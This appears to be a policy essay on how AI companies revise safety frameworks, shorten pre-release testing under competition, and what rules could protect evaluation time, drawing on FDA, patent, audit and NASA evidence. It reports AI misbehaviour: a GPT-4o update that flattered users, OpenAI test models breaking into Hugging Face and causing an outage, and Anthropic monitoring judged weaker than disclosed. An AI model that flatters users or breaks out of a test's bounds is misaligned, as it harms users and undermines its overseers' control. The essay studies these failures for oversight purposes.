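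These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply copying a careless rival, but the least careful company still has some influence over everyone else. Suppose OpenAI plans 60 days of work on safeguards, and a rival releases a similar model after ten. OpenAI might have better safeguards than the rival after 20 days and drop the other 40. A third company could then cite OpenAI's release and do slightly more than OpenAI did, which might also be much less than the third company had planned.

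Google DeepMind reasons similarly about misuse. If other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, it considers the extra risk from releasing its own model likely to be low. This reasoning can be correct for each release and still be dangerous across the industry. If five companies each add an independent 1% chance of a disaster, the combined chance is about 5%.

Anthropic's clauses about competitors are the most detailed, and they apply to models that could automate AI research. Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. It also promises that if it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained these risks, it will match or exceed their precautions and delay for as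 long as that takes. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic as committing to hold back only when it is ahead, which leaves out the second promise.

When Anthropic is ahead, the delay it has promised lasts only as long as its lead, even if containing the risk takes longer. If containment takes six months and the nearest rival is two months behind, the clause guarantees a delay of only about two months. Anthropic added in April 2026 that it may also pause in other circumstances, so these clauses set a minimum.

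Anthropic's policy also makes it harder for executives to justify risks by pointing to rivals. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's risk is relatively small given other companies' models, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

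### Correcting a promise or lowering it

A company may weaken a promise because it made the promise before anyone knew how much time and money keeping it would take. Or it may know how much is needed and not want to spend it while its rivals don't. Both explanations can fit the same announcement, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

If a company weakens a rule to correct a mistake, it should have records of what the old rule required, such as the hours its testers spent, and should use the time it saves for better testing. It should also tighten some other rules, because people who guess at costs and risks will make some rules too weak. If the company is responding to rivals, the change is more likely to come shortly before a launch that would have broken the old rule, and the company is more likely to use the time saved to launch earlier.

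Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, required a comprehensive assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months of improvements made after initial training. Effective compute is the computing power a company uses multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. If both tripled in a year, effective compute would grow ninefold and a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months, so the three-month rule would have triggered most of the assessments.

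In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between assessments from three months to six, which roughly halves their number. It said the shorter interval had forced teams to run frequent evaluations instead of making them more comprehensive and improving their methods. This is plausible. Six months contain about 130 working days, so if a thorough evaluation takes a team 30 days, running two leaves 70 days to develop better tests, and running one leaves 100. Anthropic could also have hired more testers, but people who can design these tests are scarce.

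The company also disclosed at the time that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late. It added that testers might have gotten slightly better performance from the models in some evaluations by using standard techniques. It judged that both lapses posed minimal risk. *Anthropic Updates Its Responsible Scaling Policy With New Danger Thresholds* describes the revision as fixing procedural gaps the company had admitted to.

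A delay of three days in three months hardly matters. The incomplete elicitation is more serious, because it may have led the tests to underestimate what the models could do. We would also expect incomplete elicitation from testers who had too little time, which supports Anthropic's explanation, but nobody has shown that a shortage of time caused it.

In the same revision, Anthropic replaced a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation with a requirement to match the effort that potential attackers would make. The new rule ties effort to need, whereas 1% could be far too much or far too little. But outsiders can check a percentage much more easily than whether a company has matched potential attackers' effort. Overall, the October 2024 changes look more like corrections than concessions, though records of how testers spent their time before and after the revision would be better evidence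 than Anthropic's explanation.

### Changes just before a launch

Two of Anthropic's 2025 revisions are harder to judge because of their timing. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and had promised to define the evaluations for each new level by the time it developed models at the level below. On March 31 it dropped this promise, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't emerge in distinct levels. In May it was about to launch its first model with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

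On May 14, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new version no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, or against any insider a state had compromised. Eight days later, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic argued that the weapons risk at this level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees who could take the weights. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been just as reasonable a year earlier. The timing is consistent with Anthropic having found that it could not meet the old standard before the launch, but also with staff having examined the rule closely only once they had to apply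 it.

A dated estimate from the security team could show whether the launch date influenced the revision. It probably did if the team had told executives in April that protection against insiders would take another six months. It probably didn't if the team had already finished that protection, or had argued for months that the rule was a mistake.

OpenAI also revised its framework on April 15, 2025, the day before it released o3 and o4-mini. It judged that neither model reached its High danger level, so it doesn't seem to have needed the new rules to release them. The revision may have made later models easier to release.

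Fortune makes the change look larger than it was by contrasting the new framework with OpenAI's earlier promise not to release any model with more than a medium risk. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) rated a model's risk after adding safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could already qualify as medium. The April 2025 version also allows the release of such a model if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The clause about rivals loosened the framework more clearly.

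Critics disagreed more about how much the revision committed OpenAI to than about its direction. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on an online forum, praises the new version for its clearer structure and for covering the risk that a misaligned model causes harm inside the company. But the post argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because it generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work. Without such a standard, a safeguards team with ten days left can report that it has met the requirement as easily as a team with 60.

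### The end of fixed intervals

OpenAI and Google also started with numerical triggers for testing. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, OpenAI's trigger would have required tests about every four months, and Google's sixfold trigger about every ten. Both companies have since dropped these triggers.

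Three rivals abandoned similar rules, but that doesn't show why they did. All three may have found that effective compute was a poor guide to when models became more dangerous, especially as the companies began to rely more on training with rewards. But each may also have found it easier to drop its interval once the others no longer had one. It would help to know how often each company's testers missed the old triggers, and whether the company then postponed a launch.

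Companies have tightened other rules, as we would expect if they were learning from experience. Google has added a lower set of thresholds, so that some risk assessments start before a model can cause severe harm, and raised its security standard. In 2026 Anthropic gave its trust the power to request outside reviews. But every change to the fixed intervals between tests has lengthened or removed them.

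The largest loosening came in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next danger level. The version in force in May 2025 still made deployment depend on the required safeguards. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

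Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one company paused while others went ahead with weaker protections, those companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but wanted to prepare for it. The rewrite was also partly a correction, because the company had found that specifying controls for future models in advance was too rigid.

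Anthropic's argument for the rewrite depends on what rivals would do during a pause. A pause could leave the world worse off if they would keep going and release more dangerous models than Anthropic's. But if some of them would slow down too, or if regulators would act because a leading company had stopped, the old promise was worth more than Anthropic now thinks. Every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and if they all do, none of them will pause, even if all of them would prefer to.

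Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals in place of its old commitments. It describes the goals as ambitious but achievable, not as hard commitments, so they are targets in the sense used here. The company promises to grade its own progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. Anthropic calls this a forcing function for work that can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. Even under this weaker promise, it announced the delay in pretraining nine months later.

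OpenAI moved in the opposite direction in autumn 2026, after its models' escapes. By August it considered its original framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. In September it proposed requiring safety documents before further frontier training. At the time, it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing a framework for these practices. Its November rules include the reviews described earlier, which come before internal and public use.

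These reviews add points at which someone can stop a model before customers expect it. They also make the rules stricter, which is evidence that companies don't revise their rules only under pressure to go faster. But OpenAI made the changes after its models had broken into another company's systems, so they are better evidence that it learned from a failure than that it had anticipated one.

OpenAI now makes an argument similar to Anthropic's. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company describes its pause in training as a competitive disadvantage and argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground. It wants all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed limits, but it has not specified the first limit or how a company would show that its safeguards are adequate. If both companies are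 sincere, they should accept stricter promises once their rivals are under the same rules. Refusing even then would be strong evidence that competition was only an excuse for avoiding those promises.

### Promises with dates

A few promises had deadlines that outsiders could check.

| Promise | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Companies at the Seoul summit would publish safety frameworks | February 2025 | 12 of the 20 that eventually signed had published one by late 2025 |
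| xAI would replace its draft framework with a revised one | May 2025 | xAI published it in August 2025 |
| Google would publish a safety report for each major new model | March 2025, for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google published a model card about three weeks after launch |
| Anthropic would publish a risk report every 3–6 months | From February 2026 | It published one in February and another on the risks as of July |

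OpenAI and other companies made the Seoul pledge in May 2024 and had until the next summit, in Paris, to keep it. Nine months was probably enough time, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already published frameworks that others could copy, and writing a policy is much quicker than carrying it out. The companies that missed the deadline may have lacked staff or interest, or may not have thought their models were dangerous enough to need a framework. Few of them were leading AI developers, so competition to launch fastest probably doesn't explain most of the missed deadlines.

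xAI is a better test because it was competing at the frontier. It published a draft in February 2025, promised a revised version within three months, and took more than six. In July, while the policy was about two months overdue, it launched Grok 4. The missing document doesn't show that xAI skipped any tests. But it does show that the company would launch a major model without the policy it had promised, and the launch seems to have had priority.

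Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and published its model card, a short document like a system card, in mid-April. Google called the first release experimental and said it had already tested the model. If so, only the documentation was late, but people were using the model in the meantime and outsiders could not check the tests. A company that decides which releases count can postpone its own deadline by calling a release experimental.

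Google's current framework is firmer about assessment. It requires one before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, except for low-risk uses such as a small trial with trusted testers. An experimental release to the general public would presumably need an assessment too. The rule would not have made Google publish the model card sooner, because it does not cover publication of the assessment.

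### Outside judgments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

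The 54% helps answer companies that say stronger promises are impractical, because at least one competitor had already made each of them. It doesn't prove that one company could carry out all of them at once. The gap was largest for governance, where the best practices would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Governance includes who can overrule a launch date, and appointing an independent risk officer or auditor doesn't have to add weeks to a model's testing. Yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit.

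Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. They point out that without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adaptation from a lower standard. Anthropic publishes such a log, which is partly why its revisions are easier to criticise than those of companies that explain less.

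The researchers work at SaferAI, an organisation that promotes stronger risk management, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Their study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. It also scores what companies wrote, not what they did, so a company could raise its score by making many promises and then ignoring them, while one with vague rules might wait whenever its testers asked. OpenAI's framework doesn't set a testing period, but Not For Private Gain quotes Zico Kolter's testimony that the board's safety committee had formally requested delays twice and had many times asked for information or more data before its final review.

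Laws may also encourage vaguer promises. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that expects fines has a reason to remove firm deadlines even if it isn't worried about rivals. This motive is less likely to explain Anthropic's rewrite, because the company handles its legal duties in a separate document.

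In an October 2026 review, METR examined whether one of Anthropic's risk reports supported its conclusion that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

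Anthropic had therefore kept its promise to publish a report, but the report didn't provide enough evidence to rule out the danger. METR doesn't attribute the weaknesses to a shortage of time, and some may come from the difficulty of the science. Extra weeks should have produced noticeably better evidence if Anthropic had rushed the report, but would have helped much less if nobody knows how to rule out misalignment in such models.

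METR's review took longer than the 30 days Anthropic's policy gives outside reviewers. METR dates the exercise from August to October and published the result on October 20, so it took at least 50 days, though some of that time may have gone into arranging access and agreeing on what METR could publish. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, before METR had finished, and its policy didn't require either launch to wait.

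## Do shorter reviews miss more problems?

A company that launches before a review is finished takes an extra risk only if the rest of the review would have found a problem serious enough to act on. Nobody has measured how often that happens with AI models. Researchers have studied the effect of review time on medicines, patents and company accounts, where they can compare hundreds or thousands of past decisions.

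### Drugs approved just before a deadline

For two decades before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. That year, a law let it charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers. In return, it had to complete 90% of its reviews on time. It had six months for drugs that promised a major improvement in treatment and 12 months (later ten) for most others. If it missed the target, it could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees.

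*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The near-deadline drugs had more safety problems after they went on sale. They included the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, as CTV News reported.

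The FDA challenged the study's data. Its drug chief, Janet Woodcock, also told reporters that the agency doesn't approve drugs before it is ready and can refuse approval if it has doubts about safety. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that Carpenter admitted some mistakes but said the FDA's own records also contained errors. In the revised figures, 15% of the 88 near-deadline drugs had severe safety problems, compared with 5% of the others. That is about 13 drugs, rather than the four or five expected at the 5% rate. With so few cases, correcting the records of a handful of drugs could change the result considerably.

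*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the comparison with 337 drugs, adjusting for the disease each drug treated, how new the treatment was and how experienced the manufacturer was. The table gives odds ratios, which show how many times as high the odds of each problem were for near-deadline drugs. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

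| Later problem | 2008 study | 2012 study | 95% range, 2012 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 6.9 | 1.5 to 32 |
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind on a label | 4.4 | 3.3 | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Manufacturer stops selling a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 | 0.8 to 2.9 |

*Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli's comment on the 2012 study, reports that the study had clear errors in its data and left out obvious influences. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli had already criticised the 2008 study on the FDA's behalf. With so few withdrawals, a real effect could easily miss statistical significance, so the link is plausible but unproven.

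The link, if it is real, is with approval close to a deadline, not with short reviews. A drug approved in month six of a six-month review had been reviewed for twice as long as one approved in month three. The near-deadline drugs may have been harder cases. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after missing a deadline, and those had taken even longer. If hard cases were the whole explanation, including those drugs should have made the difference between the groups smaller.

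The deadlines affected when the FDA made its decisions. Once the six-month limit applied, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. No such peak existed before. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the deadlines hurt work done at the end of a review, such as writing safety labels and consulting outside advisers. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels.

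At an AI company, the work left until the end includes checking the final safeguards, and the UK AI Security Institute could not complete that check on GPT-5.5. An AI company's testers may also be under more pressure than FDA reviewers, because they work for the seller. But deadlines also speed up access to drugs, and Carpenter and colleagues accept that this benefit may have outweighed the safety problems.

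### Patent examiners with less time

Studies of patent examiners measure the effect of time more directly. In the United States, an examiner's pay grade determines how many hours they get for each application. Each promotion cuts that time by 10–15%, and examiners in the highest grade get about half as long as those in the lowest.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the additional patents were below average in quality.

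Because Frakes and Wasserman compared the same examiners before and after promotion, the result can't come from the patent office promoting more lenient people. Promoted examiners also have more experience and may work faster, but experience builds gradually, whereas promotion cuts their time allowance all at once. Greater skill also wouldn't explain why the extra patents were weaker.

IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) gives figures from Frakes and Wasserman's work on 1.4 million applications. Examiners near the top of the scale had a 29% higher grant rate than those near the bottom. The pair estimated that doubling everyone's time would lower the share of applications granted by 19 percentage points. They also found that examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, so doubling the time for 100 applications would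 take another 1,900 hours and prevent 19 patents, or one for every 100 hours. This is rough because doubling junior examiners' time would give them far more time than any examiner in the data had.

Patent examiners with less time grant more patents because the law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who finds no reason to refuse it has to grant it. If applicants had to prove their case, a rushed examiner would refuse more applications. Similarly, cutting the tests of an AI model makes a launch more likely if the company launches unless testers find a problem, but less likely if testers must first show that the model is safe enough.

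This is the best evidence that people scrutinise less when they have less time. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI, because examiners search by hand through hundreds of routine cases, while a company can run many of its tests automatically. The result is more relevant to reading transcripts and redesigning tests, which still depend on people's time.

### Audits that had to finish sooner

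In 2002 and 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules that gave larger listed companies less time to file their annual reports. The deadline fell from 90 days after the end of the financial year to 75 days, and later to 60 for the largest companies. Auditors therefore had to finish sooner.

Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that the quality of reported earnings fell only at companies where the new limit shortened the time between the end of the year and the audit report. They interpret this decline as a sign of worse audits. The effect was stronger at the smaller of the affected companies, and stronger after the first change than after the second. The companies' own accountants also had less time, so auditors may not have been responsible for all of the decline.

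A launch date should likewise do no harm if testers would have finished before it anyway. The second change may have had a smaller effect because auditors had learned to start earlier, as AI testers can by working on earlier checkpoints. Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who stressed how hard it is to obtain and judge complex valuations under time pressure. Valuations call for a lot of judgement, as does deciding whether a model behaved well only because it recognised a test.

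Announcing earnings before an audit is finished can affect auditors' judgment even without a tighter deadline. *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* describes an experiment with audit partners and senior managers. They were less likely to recommend corrections if the company had already announced its earnings, because the announcement put pressure on them to adopt management's goals. The effect disappeared when the board's audit committee took an active part in accounting questions and contacted the auditors itself.

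The closest equivalent at an AI company is a launch date that executives have announced before the tests are complete. Any delay would then be public, so testers may hesitate to report a problem that would cause one, even if they had plenty of time to find it. If AI testers react as auditors do, a board committee that questions them directly could help without lengthening the schedule.

### A countdown at NASA

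The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had fallen from the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam, and named schedule pressure as one of the causes.

NASA wanted to launch a key part of the International Space Station by February 19, 2004, and managers had a screensaver that counted down to it. Foam had damaged a booster rocket on a flight in October 2002. Grounding the shuttle until engineers understood the problem would have made the launch date very hard to meet. Managers instead let the deadline for explaining the foam loss fall after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not obtain them.

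One accident can't show how much schedule pressure adds to the risk. To measure that, researchers would have to compare accident rates on flights with and without it. The two shuttle flights before Columbia's faced the same target date and landed safely. Foam had been falling off the tank since the first shuttle flight in 1981, and managers had grown used to it, so they might have flown Columbia even without a deadline. The investigators also knew how the flight had ended. If they had examined a safe flight as closely, they would probably have found schedule pressure there too.

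The case does show how an organisation working to a deadline can fail to deal with a danger it already knows about. NASA engineers wanted to investigate the foam, but managers postponed the investigation instead of the flight. An AI company does the same if it runs out of time to finish a test before launch and finishes it afterwards.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail a problem that testers failed to stop. On April 24, 2025, the company began releasing a GPT-4o update that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI thinks several changes contributed, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

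Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although its researchers were studying related problems. It released the update on the basis of the good results despite the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

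More of the same testing would not have helped. A longer trial with users would have measured more precisely how much they liked the update, but people often like flattery, and OpenAI had trained the model partly on their approval. Extra time would have helped if someone had used it to investigate the testers' unease. For example, they could have written a few hundred conversations in which a user proposes a bad idea, and compared how often the old and new versions agreed. That would probably have taken only days.

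OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline or a rival in its explanation, so the case is weak evidence about rushed reviews. It is better evidence that a company can give too much weight to what it has already measured. The ten weeks of outside testing before GPT-4o's original launch could not have caught this behaviour, which came from an update almost a year later.

OpenAI promised to let problems like this block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' impressions. This change need not make reviews longer. OpenAI also promised to let volunteers try some models before release, which may lengthen some reviews.

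By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout was complete, the public had made it clear to OpenAI that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault lasting a few days could affect a great many people.

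### An escape before the final checkpoint

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, pre-release models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal hacking test. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a research model meant only for internal use carried out much of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

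Apollo Research argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this danger, because it arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who waits for the version that a company plans to release may never see an internal research model, even with 30 days for testing instead of ten.

Apollo also notes that many risks depend on a company's controls and procedures as much as on the model. OpenAI's report supports this, since it concludes that the safeguards on the company's public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. An outsider who tested only the model would not have discovered that the internal tests lacked these safeguards.

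A favourable result may cover only a narrow set of risks. On July 9, Apollo Research reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used for comparison. This finding doesn't contradict the break-in that month, but it would have been a mistake to treat it as a general assurance of safety. Apollo was looking for deception and sabotage, whereas OpenAI describes the break-in as a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

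OpenAI's report describes related behaviour dating back to May, including an outage that its agents caused in early July. An outsider with access to the company's internal records from May would have had about two months to spot the danger. They might still have missed it, since OpenAI's own staff were better placed to notice and did not prevent the break-in. Apollo Research, which stands to gain from such access, has since begun a four-month pilot inside OpenAI, which it announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

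The UK AI Security Institute also recommends repeated testing, with a round when a model surpasses the previous best, when a company gives it new tools, and when outside research reveals new ways to draw out its abilities. Each round still needs enough time. An evaluator who gets three days with an early checkpoint may find only its obvious faults, even if it is the right model to test.

### Problems that a company can't fix later

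AI companies can correct some mistakes much faster than drug companies can, which weakens the comparison with drugs for those mistakes but not for others. OpenAI replaced its flattering update within a week, while Vioxx was on sale for more than five years.

| Problem missed before release | What the company can do afterwards | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot flatters its users | Restore the old version | Decisions people made on its advice |
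| Users get around the safeguards of a hosted model | Improve the filters and block accounts | Attacks, and instructions that people have saved |
| A model with public weights has a dangerous ability | Warn people and stop offering downloads | Every copy already downloaded |
| Someone steals the weights | Improve security for later models | The thief's copy |

Suppose testers drop ten days of work that had a 10% chance of revealing a serious problem, and the problem does $1 million of harm a day. If the company hosts the model and fixes the problem after five days, the expected harm from dropping the work is $0.5 million. If the weights are public and people keep using the model for two years, the expected harm is $73 million. If a ten-day delay costs $10 million, it makes sense to drop the work when the model is hosted, but doing so is reckless when the weights are public.

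A fast fix also depends on someone noticing the problem. Millions of people could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, and many had a reason to complain, but a person who gets help with a weapon from a model has every reason to keep quiet. Vioxx stayed on sale so long partly because heart attacks are common and a doctor can rarely tell which ones a drug caused. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for harms that are hard to see or impossible to reverse.

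Nobody can repeat the drug study for AI models yet, because only about a dozen evaluations have published durations. If 15% of rushed models and 5% of the others had serious problems, researchers would need about 140 models in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company could learn more by completing, after each launch, the tests it had dropped beforehand. If it completed 50 such tests in a year and five revealed serious problems, it would know that about one in ten of the dropped tests would have caught a serious problem.

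## What rules could separate the estimate from the release date?

A company can correct its testers' estimate before the people who choose the launch date see it. Lawmakers can set a minimum period for safety work, require that work to be finished before launch, or place outsiders inside the company to see the original plan.

### Correcting an estimate with past records

Reference class forecasting bases an estimate on how long similar jobs took rather than on how the planners imagine the next one going. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the idea in 1979, and Flyvbjerg later developed it into a procedure for large construction projects.

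Suppose testers plan a 15-day evaluation. Someone first collects records of ten comparable evaluations, all of models that were clearly more capable than their predecessors, and divides the time each one took by the time its testers had planned. In order, the ratios are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.3 and 3.0, so 80% of the evaluations took no more than 1.8 times their planned length.

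The company then decides how much risk of an overrun it will accept. For an 80% chance of finishing in time, it multiplies 15 by 1.8 and sets aside 27 days. For a 50% chance, it uses the median ratio, about 1.35, and sets aside 20 days. Managers may reasonably let competition influence how much risk they accept, as long as they don't change the ratios.

Ten evaluations allow only a rough answer. The range from 1.4 to 3.0 would contain the true 80% figure about 86% of the time, so the right allowance could easily be anywhere from 21 to 45 days. Published records are too sparse to help, so a company would have to use its own records or pool them with those of outside testers.

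Flyvbjerg describes the first practical use of this method in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). In 2004, planners expected a tram line in Edinburgh to cost £255 million and added 25% for contingencies, for a total of about £320 million. Based on earlier rail projects, they needed to add 57% for an 80% chance of staying within budget, for a total of £400 million. The city later combined the line with part of another, and a shortened route opened in 2014 for £776 million. The planned and completed routes differ too much for a direct comparison, but the correction did not rule out a much higher cost.

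Broader evidence on reference class forecasting is more favourable. In a comparison on real projects, it forecast both cost and time more accurately than the other common methods tested (Batselier and Vanhoucke, 2016, *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*).

However, anyone who knows the multiplier can undo it. A manager who wants a 15-day evaluation can submit a plan for 8.3 days and let the correction raise it to 15. On a construction project, this trick would eventually be detected, because if the full job still took 27 days, the recorded ratio would be 3.2 and would raise the next correction. But testers can stop on day 15, which leaves a normal-looking ratio of 1.8 in the records.

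The company should count only evaluations in which testers finished every test on their original list. It also needs someone without a stake in the launch to choose the comparable cases, because a manager in a hurry could compare a much more capable model with a series of small updates.

### Asking before anyone names a date

An easier remedy is to ask for the estimate before revealing the launch date. The head of testing lists the planned tests, the days each one needs and the staff available, and gives a copy to someone outside the launch team, such as the board's safety committee. Only then do executives name a date. If the date leaves 12 days for a 27-day plan, they have to move the launch, add testers or drop some tests. If they drop tests, the outside copy shows which ones.

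Hiding the release date from testers is hard inside a company where everyone is talking about the launch. Even if nobody tells them the date, they can guess it from the company's usual schedule or a rival's plans. It would be easier with external evaluators, who could submit their estimates before the company tells them when their access will begin.

Hiding the release date from testers removes the anchor but not their ordinary optimism, so the company should also correct their estimates using past records. Hiding the date also doesn't help when testers know that their manager wants a low figure. Even an accurate estimate doesn't stop a company from launching early, which is the main argument for minimum periods.

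### Fixed periods

The 20 business days in the EU's code of practice start when evaluators get the model. If they get it ten days late, the 20 days end ten days later, and a company that wants to give them the full period has to delay its launch.

An American executive order from June 2026 instead called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Because the period counts back from the release, government testers get less time if a model is ready late, unless the company postpones the release. The 30 days are also a maximum, so two days of access would fit the description.

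Amodei has proposed a law requiring a different kind of waiting period, meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The wait by itself would not stop the company from selling the model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh notes that its safety and security staff can still use the model during those days.

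*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule. A company would file a hash, a short code computed from a model's exact weights, with an auditor. For the next 10 days, which might later become 90, the company could use that version only for safety testing. Changing the weights changes the hash, so the company could not start the waiting period with one version and then deploy another. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

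Companies could keep training during annawang's wait. A ban on training would give them a reason to set aside fewer checkpoints for testing. New research ideas would also accumulate during a ban, so capabilities might jump when training resumed.

| Rule | Working days, roughly | What has to wait | When the clock starts | Reason for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, 20 business days | 20 | Nothing automatically; the figure is a benchmark for adequate testing | When evaluators get the model | No calculation in the code |
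| US order, up to 30 days | Up to 21 | Nothing; taking part is voluntary | Counts back from release | None public |
| Amodei's proposed law, 60–90 days | 43–64 | Using a much more capable model to improve later ones | After training | Explains the purpose, not the number |
| Anthropic's trial, 14 days | 10 | Using a new frontier model for capability research | After training | A "first small step" |
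| annawang's proposal, 10 days, possibly rising to 90 | 7–64 | All internal use except safety testing | When the company files the hash | Explains why it might rise, not why it starts at 10 |

Nobody seems to have worked out any of these numbers from a list of tests. The closest is annawang's argument that more capable models have problems that are harder to find quickly, such as ones that appear only in long tasks or when many copies work together. In the American case, outsiders can't check the reasoning. The administration was still refusing to release information on the framework in early November, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

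Anthropic's trial lasts 10 working days, about enough to test a small update, but it applies to models that advance the frontier, which are likely to need 30. The EU's 20 days would be enough for testers who had done much of the work on earlier checkpoints, but not for outsiders seeing the model for the first time. Of the current rules and proposals in the table, only Amodei's and the upper end of annawang's leave enough time for the whole job.

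Any minimum may also become the usual amount. If the rule requires 20 days of testing, a company that would have tested for 30 can stop at 20 and say it complied. Amodei argues, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes and strongly agrees with, that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that obeying it should not protect a company from liability. A company that stopped at 20 days when its own testers had asked for 30 could then still lose in court. But this would also give its lawyers a reason to discourage testers from writing their estimates down.

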